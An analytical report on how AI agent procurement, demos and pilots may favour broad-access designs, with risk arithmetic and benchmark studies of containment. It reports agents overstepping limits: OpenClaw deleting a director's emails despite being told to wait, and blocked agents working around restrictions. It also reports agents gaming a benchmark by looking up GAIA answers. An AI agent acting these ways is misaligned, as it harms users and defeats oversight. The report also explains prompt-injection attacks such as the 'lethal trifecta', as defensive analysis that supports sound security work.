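# Do procurement and demos favour the riskiest AI agent designs?

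## What is being bought, and what makes one agent design riskier than another?

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan and carry out actions through software tools, as well as to answer in text. Organisations use agents to write code, answer customers and do routine office work, and choose them largely on demonstrations, short trials and figures for time saved. The hypothesis is that this favours agents with broad access and little supervision over agents that can do less damage.

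A company that wants help with email might choose between agents from two suppliers. One agent can read, send and delete everything in a mailbox, and works through the day's messages by itself. The other reads incoming mail and drafts replies, which an employee approves before anything is sent. In a half-hour demonstration, the full-access agent empties an inbox, while the drafting agent produces a queue of work for somebody to check. Most people watching would probably prefer the full-access agent, and they would be right, given what they had seen. But they would not have seen that agent send a contract to the wrong client or delete a year of correspondence.

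Something similar happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the inbox was so large that it filled the agent's context window, roughly the working memory of a session. The software then compressed the earlier conversation to make room, and the instruction to wait did not survive intact. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Yue could not stop the agent from a phone and had to run to the computer.

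### Permissions, autonomy and containment

Permissions are the data an agent can read and the actions it can technically take. Google publishes the access levels that an outside program can request for Gmail. One level lets the program only read mail. Another lets it manage drafts and send mail. A broader one lets it read, compose and send mail and move it to the trash, but only the broadest lets it delete mail permanently. Every level that lets a program manage drafts also lets it send. So if the drafting agent in the example saves its drafts in Gmail, it has permission to send them, and only the supplier's own software prevents it from doing so. A buyer who read only the access request would see that both agents can send mail.

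Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its present task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, treats strict adherence as critical. One of its examples of excessive access is an email assistant that can write to any inbox. But permissions can also be too narrow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) relays one organisation's account of a year of internal deployments, in which overly narrow permissions left agents reasoning from partial information and broad ones let small mistakes have large consequences. The account is anecdotal but believable.

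Autonomy is how much an agent does before a person must approve or can step in. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades it by the role left to the user. The email examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | An email agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | Suggests a reply, which the user sends |
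| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act; the user can take over at any time | Shares the inbox with the user |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | Works through the inbox, asking how to treat certain clients |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when stuck or before consequential steps | Answers routine mail, asks before deleting |
| 5 | Observer | The user can watch, and can switch the agent off | Runs the mailbox and keeps a log |

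*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this kind back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the five levels above to 30 products. The level names can mislead. At level 4 the user is called an approver, but the agent acts by itself most of the time. An agent that sends nothing without approval therefore belongs near the bottom of the scale, not at level 4.

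Containment means technical limits on the damage an agent can do, such as isolated environments, narrow credentials and reversible actions. It overlaps with permissions, since a narrow credential counts as both. But two agents with the same permission to delete files can differ in containment if only one of them works on a copy that somebody can restore after a mistake.

An agent can be highly autonomous and well contained at once. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, has a "full-auto" mode in which it works without asking for approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) says this mode is possible because the agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do. How well the sandbox limits damage depends on how well someone has configured it. Feng and colleagues allow that even a level 5 agent may be justified in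 a closed environment, and they also describe an agent that runs all day unsupervised with a calculator as its only tool. An agent can also have little autonomy and loose containment. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, describes a software agent that can browse the web and modify files, but only with human approval at each step. Counting how many buyers choose autonomous agents therefore does not test whether they favour risky designs.

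Yue's case shows why the definition needs the word "technical". The order to wait limited the agent's autonomy only through text in a conversation, and the agent had permission to delete throughout. IMDA advises organisations to block a tool through access controls, so that the agent cannot call it, and to rely less on instructions in the prompt.

### Risk

A serious incident is an unauthorised or mistaken action that causes costly or irreversible harm. The risk of an agent is the chance of a serious incident per task, *p*, multiplied by the loss it causes, *L*:

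risk per task = *p* × *L*

Autonomy mainly raises *p*, the probability of harm. If each step an agent takes has a small chance *q* of a serious error, the chance of at least one over *T* steps with no human check is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*, which for small *q* is close to *q* × *T*. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) therefore treats the number of steps between human checkpoints as a multiplier on the probability of harm. Autonomy also raises *L* somewhat, because a mistake continues longer before anyone notices.

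Permissions mainly affect *L*, because they limit what one mistake can reach. They also raise *p* when they expose the agent to strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content an agent reads, to divert it from its user's task. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that gets a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. An email agent regularly reads what strangers write, and if it can also send and delete emails, a stranger who takes it over can in effect do the same.

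Containment lowers *L*. It can also lower *p* if isolation keeps hostile content from reaching the agent. But it helps with some harms more than others. For example, a backup restores deleted mail but can't undo the leak of a confidential document.

An invented example shows how the factors combine. Suppose each step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of going seriously wrong and a task takes ten steps. The full-access agent then has a *p* of about 1 in 10,000, and if each incident costs £200,000, its risk is £20 per task. For the drafting agent, suppose the employee catches nine errors in ten and the worst outcome is a bad letter costing £20,000. Its risk is £0.20 per task, a hundred times less, because both factors are ten times smaller. Suppose also that the full-access agent saves £6 of staff time per task and the drafting agent saves £4. The full-access agent would look better in a trial where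 nothing goes wrong, but after subtracting risk, it loses £14 per task while the drafting agent gains £3.80.

If an incident with the full-access agent also cost only £20,000, its risk would be £2 per task, and it would come out slightly ahead, at £4 against £3.80. A riskier agent is sometimes the better purchase, so a market full of risky agents would not by itself prove that anyone had chosen badly. The hypothesis has to mean that buyers end up with more risk than they would accept if they could see it and had to pay for it.

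Multiplying *p* by *L* also treats a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever the products match, but they are not equal for a firm that the catastrophe would bankrupt. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* holds that detecting and reversing errors is not enough when the harm is irreversible and larger than an organisation can tolerate. Either the agent must lack permission to take the action, or the action must go through a separate channel with its own authorisation.

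A careful design varies its limits with the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lets low-risk reading proceed under narrow, logged access and requires fresh approval from the owner for external messages, deletions and payments. IMDA published a case study of a company, Dayos, that sorted its internal IT requests in a similar way. Its agent settles about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30% it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and production deployments. On a scorecard that counts tickets closed without an engineer, this agent gets about 60%, and a rival that also ran the production deployments by itself would score higher.

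### How an agent enters an organisation

A formal purchase typically involves a demonstration, a pilot, a security review, a contract and configuration, though the order varies and some buyers skip steps. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities about how they buy AI. One sourcing specialist opened the file of a past IT purchase. Ten evaluators had scored each supplier's written proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, neither of which concerns the damage the product could do. They had then met to pick three suppliers for a live demonstration.

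A pilot is a time-limited trial of a product on the buyer's own work before a full purchase. The cities did not always get one, because they had to sign a contract before they could use any system behind a supplier's paywall. Security review was compulsory in some cities and advisory in others. Reviewers looked at protection against data breaches, ease of use and fit with existing software. The contract then fixed the price and, where the city had negotiated it, who would pay for damage. Cities often did not renegotiate, and three employees later regretted terms they had agreed to before any harm appeared. The interviews took place in 2023 and 2024 and covered AI of every kind, so they are evidence about the steps in buying AI but provide little evidence about agents in particular. Private companies may well buy AI differently.

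The last step, configuration, determines much of the risk. Someone connects the product to real accounts and decides which actions need approval. Depending on those settings, the same email product could become either of the two agents in the opening example. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then alter contracts and approve payments. So the buyer gets a product with a range of possible settings, and a bias towards risk could enter through the choice of either.

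Organisations adopt many agents without a formal purchase. In some of the cities, employees could use free tools, or buy cheap ones with a purchasing card, without telling anyone. One IT director learned of such tools only after departments had bought them. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) describes two further gaps in government buying. Some products that agencies buy as ordinary software contain AI components, and systems that an agency builds itself never go through procurement. A procurement director in the city interviews explained that spending thresholds are meant to identify the riskiest projects by price. Price is a poor guide to an agent's risk. OpenClaw is open source, but IMDA warns organisations against installing it on a main work device that holds sensitive data, because its default settings are permissive.

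### Four premises

The hypothesis rests on four premises, and each could turn out false while the others hold.

1. Trials miss rare harm. An incident that occurs once in thousands of tasks will probably not occur in a pilot of a few hundred. OpenClaw had handled a test inbox well for weeks before it reached Yue's real one, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.
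2. Broad access improves what trials show. An agent that can reach more systems should finish more tasks with fewer interruptions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* states the trade-off directly: tighter containment also reduces what the agent can do.
3. Sellers cannot prove containment. This is a case of information asymmetry, in which the seller knows more about the product's quality than the buyer. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied the disclosure sheets that AI suppliers fill in for US local governments and found that suppliers often treat them as marketing.
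4. Whoever chooses does not bear the loss. A manager may get the credit for hours saved while another department, or customers who took no part in the purchase, pay for the incident. Economists call a cost of the kind that falls on those customers an externality.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) analyses the relation between a user and an AI agent as a principal-agent problem, the economist's term for the difficulties of delegating work. Premise 4 adds a second such problem, between the organisation and the employee who picks the agent on its behalf.

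The premises offer two explanations for why buyers might choose riskier agents. Premises 1, 2 and 3 together describe an ignorant buyer, who would pay for containment but cannot see it. Premises 2 and 4 describe an indifferent buyer, who could know the risk exactly and still choose the agent that looks better because someone else will bear the losses. Both explanations depend on premise 2. Without it, trials would fail to reveal risk but would not favour it, and buyers would pick dangerous agents about as often as safe ones. However, price could still favour dangerous agents if buyers cannot see containment, because a supplier who leaves it out saves money and can charge less.

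Even if all four premises are true, they support only the claim that demos and pilots favour riskier designs, meaning that the riskier of two agents wins more often than it would if the buyer were informed and bore the loss. They don't support the much stronger claim that demos and pilots favour the riskiest designs. An agent that goes badly wrong once in twenty tasks will fail in front of the buyer and lose the sale, and a security reviewer may reject one that requires administrator rights to everything. The designs most likely to get through have a small *p* and a very large *L*, because a pilot reveals *p* only when it is large and reveals little about *L*.

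## What can a demo or pilot show about risk?

A demonstration shows that an agent can do one task under conditions that suit it. The supplier picks the task, tidies the data and words the instruction, and if the demonstration is recorded, the supplier also chooses which take to show. Nobody present is trying to hijack the agent. The buyer can rule out products that cannot do the task at all, but learns little about how often the agent fails on other work and almost nothing about how bad the failures are.

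Studies that have agents repeat the same tasks give some idea of how much this matters. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop computer tasks. One strong agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% on all ten. On about 42% of the tasks, then, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A supplier could show an audience a success by recording any task from the 78%, or by rehearsing each task ten times and performing one from the 36% live.

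The wording of instructions also affects results. When the researchers rewrote them to spell out what would count as success, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved on all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%. A supplier who writes a demonstration knows exactly what success will look like, but an employee typing a request between meetings often has not thought about it. Cosmetic changes to the computer's environment had a smaller effect, lowering the same rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61% to 56% and making no statistically clear difference to the other two models in that test.

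Those models are no longer the newest, and some newer ones are steadier, at least on some work. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of a set of multi-stage analytical tasks. In the group of tasks labelled "stop", GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three attempts at every task it got right at least once. In the group labelled "divert", 11 of 13 agents had no task that they got right all three times, and the best agent did so on only 11% of tasks. The failures in that group recurred from one attempt to the next. A buyer can find a recurring failure fairly easily, because one honest trial exposes it, but an intermittent failure might not appear during a demonstration.

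The benchmark scores in a sales presentation can have the same weakness. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. It points out that published scores too often come from a single run and that researchers rarely state how many runs they made.

### What a pilot adds

In a pilot, the buyer's employees write the instructions and the data are as messy as usual. The agent attempts perhaps a few hundred tasks in front of people who know what a good result looks like.

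Research on AI-written code suggests that this last point matters a lot. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real programming problems that uses automated tests to check each solution. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain three of the software projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that had passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after criticism, so METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Still, a pilot with a competent reviewer would have exposed within days a problem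 that a demo ending with a screen of passed tests would have hidden.

Even a pilot lasting a few weeks may not include the year-end accounts or an unusually large mailbox. Attackers have little reason to target an agent that few people know about and that handles a few hundred tasks, so a pilot provides almost no evidence about prompt injection unless the buyer plants hostile content. Employees also probably watch an agent more closely in its first month than they will in its second year.

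Suppose, however, that a pilot matched later use in every respect. It would usually still be too short.

### The rule of three

If *p* is again the chance of a serious incident per task, and tasks are independent of one another, the chance that *n* tasks pass without an incident is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

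(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So the bound is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent runs 100 tasks without a serious incident, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its incident rate at about 3%. The buyer therefore cannot rule out an agent that causes a serious incident once in every 34 tasks.

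Doctors have used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) credit it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and apply it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series recorded a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the risk of one ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. They concluded that recommending a technique as the method of choice based on one such series was "premature or even irresponsible". They also warned that a high upper bound doesn't show that an operation is dangerous. A small series has a high bound because it contains little information, and the operation may be as safe as any other.

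The rule can overstate what a pilot shows, for two reasons. It assumes that tasks are independent, but a hundred near-identical invoices are closer to one test repeated than to a hundred tests. It also covers only the conditions the pilot included. If Summer Yue's test inbox was never large enough to fill OpenClaw's context window, another thousand tasks on it would not have shown what happens when the window fills.

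The rule also assumes that somebody notices every incident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, says that readers of a report of zero harms should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. If employees notice only half of an agent's serious incidents, 100 tasks that look clean count as only 50, and the bound doubles to 6%. They could realistically miss a leaked document, which may do no visible harm for months. OpenAI uses an automated monitor to check its employees' use of coding agents. IT Brief Australia reports that the monitor flagged every interaction the employees had reported themselves, plus others that might have gone unnoticed.

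### Two agents in the same pilot

An invented example shows how this can affect a purchase. Agent A has broad access, completes 90% of its tasks, and causes one serious incident per 2,000 tasks. Agent B is well contained, completes 80% of its tasks, and causes one serious incident per 20,000. A completed task is worth $20, an uncompleted task costs nothing, and a serious incident costs $20,000.

| Per task, on average | Agent A | Agent B |
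|---|---|---|
| Value of completed work | 90% × $20 = $18 | 80% × $20 = $16 |
| Loss from incidents | $20,000 ÷ 2,000 = $10 | $20,000 ÷ 20,000 = $1 |
| Net value | $8 | $15 |

Agent B is worth nearly twice as much as Agent A. A company that gave its agent 500 tasks a week would gain about $390,000 a year from B. It would gain about $208,000 from A, after losing $260,000 to about 13 incidents.

Now the company runs a pilot of 100 tasks with each agent. The chance that A causes at least one incident is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^100, or about 5%. For B it is about 0.5%. In roughly 95 cases out of 100, neither agent causes an incident, so the company can compare only their completion rates. With 100 independent tasks each, A will complete more than B about 97% of the time. The company will therefore almost always see A's $2 advantage in completed work but not B's $9 advantage in avoided losses.

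The company would need to run about 6,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one incident with A, and about 60,000 with B. If sixty companies each ran a 100-task pilot of A, about three would see an incident and the other 57 would not. Those three would also be misled, because one incident in 100 tasks suggests a rate of 1%, which is twenty times A's true rate.

Assuming the worst doesn't help a cautious buyer choose between the two agents. Both had a clean record in 100 tasks, so the rule of three allows each a rate of up to 3%. Since 3% of $20,000 is $600 per task, neither looks worth having. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using the bound this way. It recommends being candid rather than conservative, which means starting from everything the buyer already knows and then adjusting for the trial. Suppose the buyer thinks an agent is equally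 likely to have A's incident rate or B's. After 100 clean tasks, the probability that it has A's rate falls from 50% to 49%. After 6,000 clean tasks, it would fall to about 6%. A clean pilot of ordinary length should hardly change anyone's mind about rare incidents, so the buyer has to rely on other evidence, such as the agent's design or its record with other customers.

The example depends on what an incident costs. If it costs *L*, A is the better purchase when

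18 − *L*/2,000 > 16 − *L*/20,000

which holds when *L* is less than about $4,400. An agent that sorts product photographs might well fall below that line. The pilot would then have led the company to the right agent, although it would have produced the same results if an incident cost $4 million.

For a busy buyer facing a loss of $20,000, the pilot's error seems temporary. A company with 500 tasks a week reaches 6,000 in twelve weeks, so it will probably discover the problem with A within a quarter and can switch. But an office with 50 tasks a week needs more than two years to reach 6,000, and switching doesn't help a company that cannot recover from the first incident.

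The incident rates here are invented, but real ones can be even lower. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding agents' runs over five months, and about 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity. That is fewer than one alert in 10,000 runs, and many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. No real conversation reached the highest severity. But the monitor was designed to detect misbehaviour by the model, so ordinary expensive mistakes may be more common. Agents from other companies may also do worse.

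### How well does passing a test predict what happens in use?

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed 140 of its readers and panel members in August 2026. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, of those whose organisations test before deployment, 61% said that in the previous twelve months at least one agent or other AI feature had passed internal testing and then caused a failure that reached customers. In an earlier wave of the survey, republished by Machine Learning Times, the figure was 50%, and a quarter of organisations had seen it happen more than once. The earlier figure covered all organisations, not only those that test before deployment, so the two do not show that such failures became more common.

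The respondents chose to take part, and people with a failure to report may have been keener to answer. The 61% also counts every organisation with at least one failure, and those that release more features have more chances to have one. If 5% of the features that pass testing go on to fail customers, an organisation that releases twenty a year has a 64% chance of at least one failure. Tests that were right 95% of the time could therefore produce VentureBeat's result. Most of these organisations did have a recent failure after testing, but the survey does not distinguish serious incidents from merely embarrassing ones.

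Controlled tests give a better measure of the gap between succeeding once and succeeding always. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and tested 18 models on them. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

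Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent tries all right only 89% of the time. The researchers also built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, which makes failure more common than in ordinary use. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The exam tests single answers, without tools or actions, so it cannot measure the harm an agent might do. It is relevant to pilots because an agent that succeeds 97% of the time looks finished to somebody watching a few dozen tasks, but it will fail about 30 times in 1,000. How much those failures matter depends on what the agent can access.

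In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task of two agent benchmarks. GAIA involves web browsing and work with files, while τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where agents can issue refunds and change bookings. Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but a combined measure of reliability improved only a little. That measure covers whether an agent gives the same result each time, handles rephrased requests and technical faults, and is less confident when it is likely to be wrong.

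The researchers left safety out of the combined score because, they argue, an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%. The trend on safety was better, with the newest models breaking far fewer rules on τ-bench. Severe violations were rare, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind.

After removing faulty tasks, Rabanser and colleagues had 26 τ-bench tasks, with five runs of each, or 130 runs per model. By the rule of three, a model with no severe violations in those runs could still have a severe violation rate of about 2.3%, or higher, because five runs of the same task are not independent. An agent with A's incident rate would have about a 6% chance of showing an incident in 130 runs. The study is therefore good evidence about common violations, but it could not have distinguished A from B. It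 also left out attacks by hostile outsiders.

An agent can pass a test by looking up the answers. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results of the same project, reports that an audit of the software used to run the agents on GAIA found the correct answers in a folder the agents could open. In many cases, an agent had also gone straight to an online copy of the benchmark to look them up. The team blocked these routes before publishing its final results. A buyer who runs a small pilot is unlikely to check for anything like this.

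A limited release with close monitoring can catch what fixed tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model that can work by itself for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions of kinds that the pre-release tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it, and then restored limited access. The company has an interest in presenting this as a success for gradual release, but it also admits that its own tests were inadequate, which makes the account more credible. Few buyers could do the same, because OpenAI could inspect everything the model did and retrain it afterwards, while a company piloting somebody else's product may see only the finished work.

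### What a pilot does reveal

A pilot works well for finding faults that happen often. The same formula gives the chance of seeing any given fault at least once.

| True rate of the fault | Chance of seeing it in 100 tasks | Tasks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | over 99.9% | about 30 |
| 1 in 20 | 99% | about 60 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | about 300 |
| 1 in 500 | 18% | about 1,500 |
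| 1 in 2,000 (Agent A's incidents) | 5% | about 6,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 (Agent B's incidents) | 0.5% | about 60,000 |

On Princeton's tracker, the worst of the 15 agents broke a rule in about a third of tasks, so a buyer would see violations on the first day of a pilot. The best agent broke a rule in about 1% of tasks, and a 100-task pilot would more likely than not show at least one violation. Most of these violations were of low or moderate severity, so a buyer could find them without much harm.

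A pilot can also reveal overreach. An agent may open folders that its task does not require, try an action that the system blocks, or send a message when the user asked for a draft. This is usually harmless, but an agent that often does more than it was told is more likely to eventually do so where it causes harm. The harmless cases should be much more frequent than the harmful ones. Suppose there are 50 harmless cases of overreach for every serious incident. Agent A would then overreach about once in 40 tasks, and a 100-task pilot would have a 92% chance of showing it at least once, compared with 22% for Agent B. The ratio of 50 is invented and may differ between agents, but with any large ratio, a short pilot could distinguish the two far better by counting overreach than by counting incidents.

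This works only if the product logs each action and somebody reads the logs. A buyer who records only completed tasks and hours saved will lose the evidence, and may even credit the agent for a task it completed by accessing something it should not have.

A buyer needs a pilot to estimate how often incidents will happen, but not how much one would cost. Before any trial, the buyer can list what the agent's credentials allow it to read, change, send and delete, and estimate the cost of the worst single mistake. At the incident rates in the example, the choice between A and B depends on whether an incident would cost more or less than about $4,400, and another hundred clean tasks would not help the buyer estimate that.

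## Do broader permissions make an agent look better in a trial?

The company that piloted Agent A and Agent B went wrong because the contained agent completed fewer tasks. Researchers have now measured the drop in completed tasks for many kinds of containment. It ranges from zero to almost all of an agent's work, depending mostly on whether the tasks need what the containment takes away.

### How protection gets in the way

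An agent cannot do a task without the access it requires. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, points out that developers can make an agent more capable by adding tools, without adapting the model. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested the effect of removing access. They gave 12 combinations of a model and its agent software the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work on which agents normally have unrestricted access to the machine. They then repeated the tasks under restrictions like those in many large companies. The agents had no administrator rights, could change files only in a small workspace, and could reach only 205 approved internet domains. Every combination completed fewer tasks under these restrictions, with completion rates falling by 7 to 18 percentage points, and the average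 cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%.

Seven of the tasks were impossible under these restrictions. On the other 82, completion fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, and losing administrator rights accounted for about three quarters of the drop. Most of the drop came from 32 tasks for which the benchmark's own solution no longer worked, where completion fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the remaining 50 tasks it went from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance. So the agents lost little or nothing when the usual method did not need the missing access. They also discovered the restrictions only when an action failed, so a product designed to work within its restrictions might lose less.

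Blocked agents rarely gave up. They looked for workarounds, such as building a missing tool from source code, and many ran out of time. On one task, run 100 times under each condition, the agent succeeded about as often with the restrictions as without, but the median attempt cost nearly three times as much with them.

Asking for approval takes time even when the user always says yes. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that constant interruptions slow development. It has also reported about 25% more code submissions without approval prompts, although the users in that comparison had chosen whether to see them. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) tested a loosely restricted agent that had to ask before every action its sandbox could not guarantee to be safe. The agent made 6.7 requests per completed office task and 9.7 per completed command-line task, and ten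 requests in one task would dominate a half-hour demonstration.

A demonstration usually hides the work of setting an agent's permissions. For each connected system, somebody has to decide what the agent may read and where it may send data. General-purpose lists don't fit very well. In the tests by Davidovich and colleagues, the list of 205 approved internet domains included only 9 of the 30 used in the benchmark's solutions, though agents could usually find a substitute. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) notes that fixed rules can withhold access a task needs while granting sensitive access it does not. A supplier can set the permissions before a demonstration, but in a pilot this work may fall to the buyer's own staff. An agent with access to everything doesn't need this set-up, so the buyer can start using it immediately.

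False alarms can hurt an agent's performance the most. Some products screen incoming text for injected instructions, and they sometimes block harmless text. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard cut the share of tasks that the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, with no attack under way. Screening can also slow agents down. In the tests in *AttriGuard* (2026), agents took 32 to 41 seconds per task when AttriGuard checked what caused each of their actions, about three times as long as without it.

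### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) named a combination of three capabilities that lets an attacker steal data: the agent can read private data, read content that strangers can write, and send data out.

Each of these is useful. An email agent has to read private mail to help with it. If it ignored messages from strangers, it would miss every new customer. If it couldn't send anything, an employee would have to do the sending. But if an agent has all three, a stranger can email it and tell it to forward the owner's password-reset messages. The attack can work because a model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions in the text it reads. Willison points out that an agent can also leak data by requesting a web page, loading an image or giving the user a link to click.

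Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker cannot give the agent instructions, and without a way to send data out the agent cannot leak it. Other harms are still possible, since an agent that cannot send anything may still delete files.

Kim and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, measured how much guarding against the combination hinders an agent. Their system, FLOWSH, tracks what an agent has read. Once the agent has read both untrusted content and private data, FLOWSH blocks it from sending anything to anyone not entitled to see that data, unless the user approves. They wrote 17 office tasks, such as planning a week from emails and calendars, and ran each three times with the model GPT-6.2 Sol.

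Eight of the tasks did not need both untrusted and private data. With no approver available, the agent completed all 24 runs of those tasks. The other nine tasks needed both, and the agent completed only 6 of 27 runs without an approver, compared with 21 of 27 with one. The protection therefore reduced completion only on tasks with this dangerous combination, which made up more than half of the set. The researchers chose the tasks, so the proportion in a real office may differ. Still, a supplier who wants to impress an office manager will probably show an agent that reads the inbox, looks something up on the web and replies to a customer, which is the kind of task the protected agent rarely completed without an approver.

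### Completion with and without protection

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 97 tasks involving email, workplace chat, banking and travel, with attacks planted in the content the agents read. One of several defences tried on GPT-4o, then a leading model, made the agent choose its tools before it read anything untrusted, and removed its other tools. This cut the success rate of attacks from about 58% to 7.5%. Under attack, the agent also completed slightly more of its users' tasks, 56% compared with 50% without the defence.

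Narrow access reduced performance little here because many of the tasks only required reading, while the attacks required writing or sending. *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*, by Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives the example of an agent that prepares for meetings by reading email and doesn't need to send any. Choosing tools in advance fails when the agent must read something to find out what to do next. It also doesn't help when the task requires the same tools an attacker would use, as in 17% of the AgentDojo test cases.

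Another defence repeated the user's request after each action, and GPT-4o's task completion without attacks rose from 69% to 86%, while a detector did badly. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) later found the same pattern under attack. GPT-4o completed 61% of tasks with no defence, 70% with the repeated request and 32% with the detector. The paper also found that some attacks in AgentDojo overwrite information the agent needs, so completion under attack partly reflects a fault in the benchmark.

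CaMeL, a 2025 design by some of the same researchers, separates planning from reading. One model writes the whole plan as a short program before it sees any outside content, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the content, so an email can supply a date or an address but cannot add a step to the plan. According to Davidovich and colleagues, this lowered the completion rate by several points in the original tests and increased the text the model had to process to 2.8 times as much. They also report that Progent, another 2025 system, restricted individual tool calls and largely kept its completion rate.

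Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL with newer models on AgentDojo tasks divided among several cooperating agents and on 112 tasks about industrial equipment. On the AgentDojo tasks, CaMeL halved the number GPT-4.1 completed and lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate by 13 points. On the industrial tasks, GPT-5.5's rate fell by only 5 points, which could be chance. Stronger models generally lose less, although Claude Fable 5 lost 21 points on the industrial tasks. Most failures happened because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data and could not add a step it later needed. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed 41 defences and judged that 34 had a similar weakness, in that they could not handle tasks whose next steps depend on what the agent reads.

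| Tasks and model | Protection | Tasks completed, without → with | Successful attacks, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 AgentDojo tasks, GPT-4o | Tools chosen in advance | 50% → 56% (under attack) | 58% → 7.5% |
| 97 AgentDojo tasks, several agents, GPT-4.1 | CaMeL | 78% → 38% | 36% → 0.5% |
| 97 AgentDojo tasks, several agents, GPT-5.5 | CaMeL | 87% → 73% | 0% → 0% |
| 17 office tasks, GPT-6.2 Sol, no approver | Standard sandbox | 94% → 76% | 100% → 8% |
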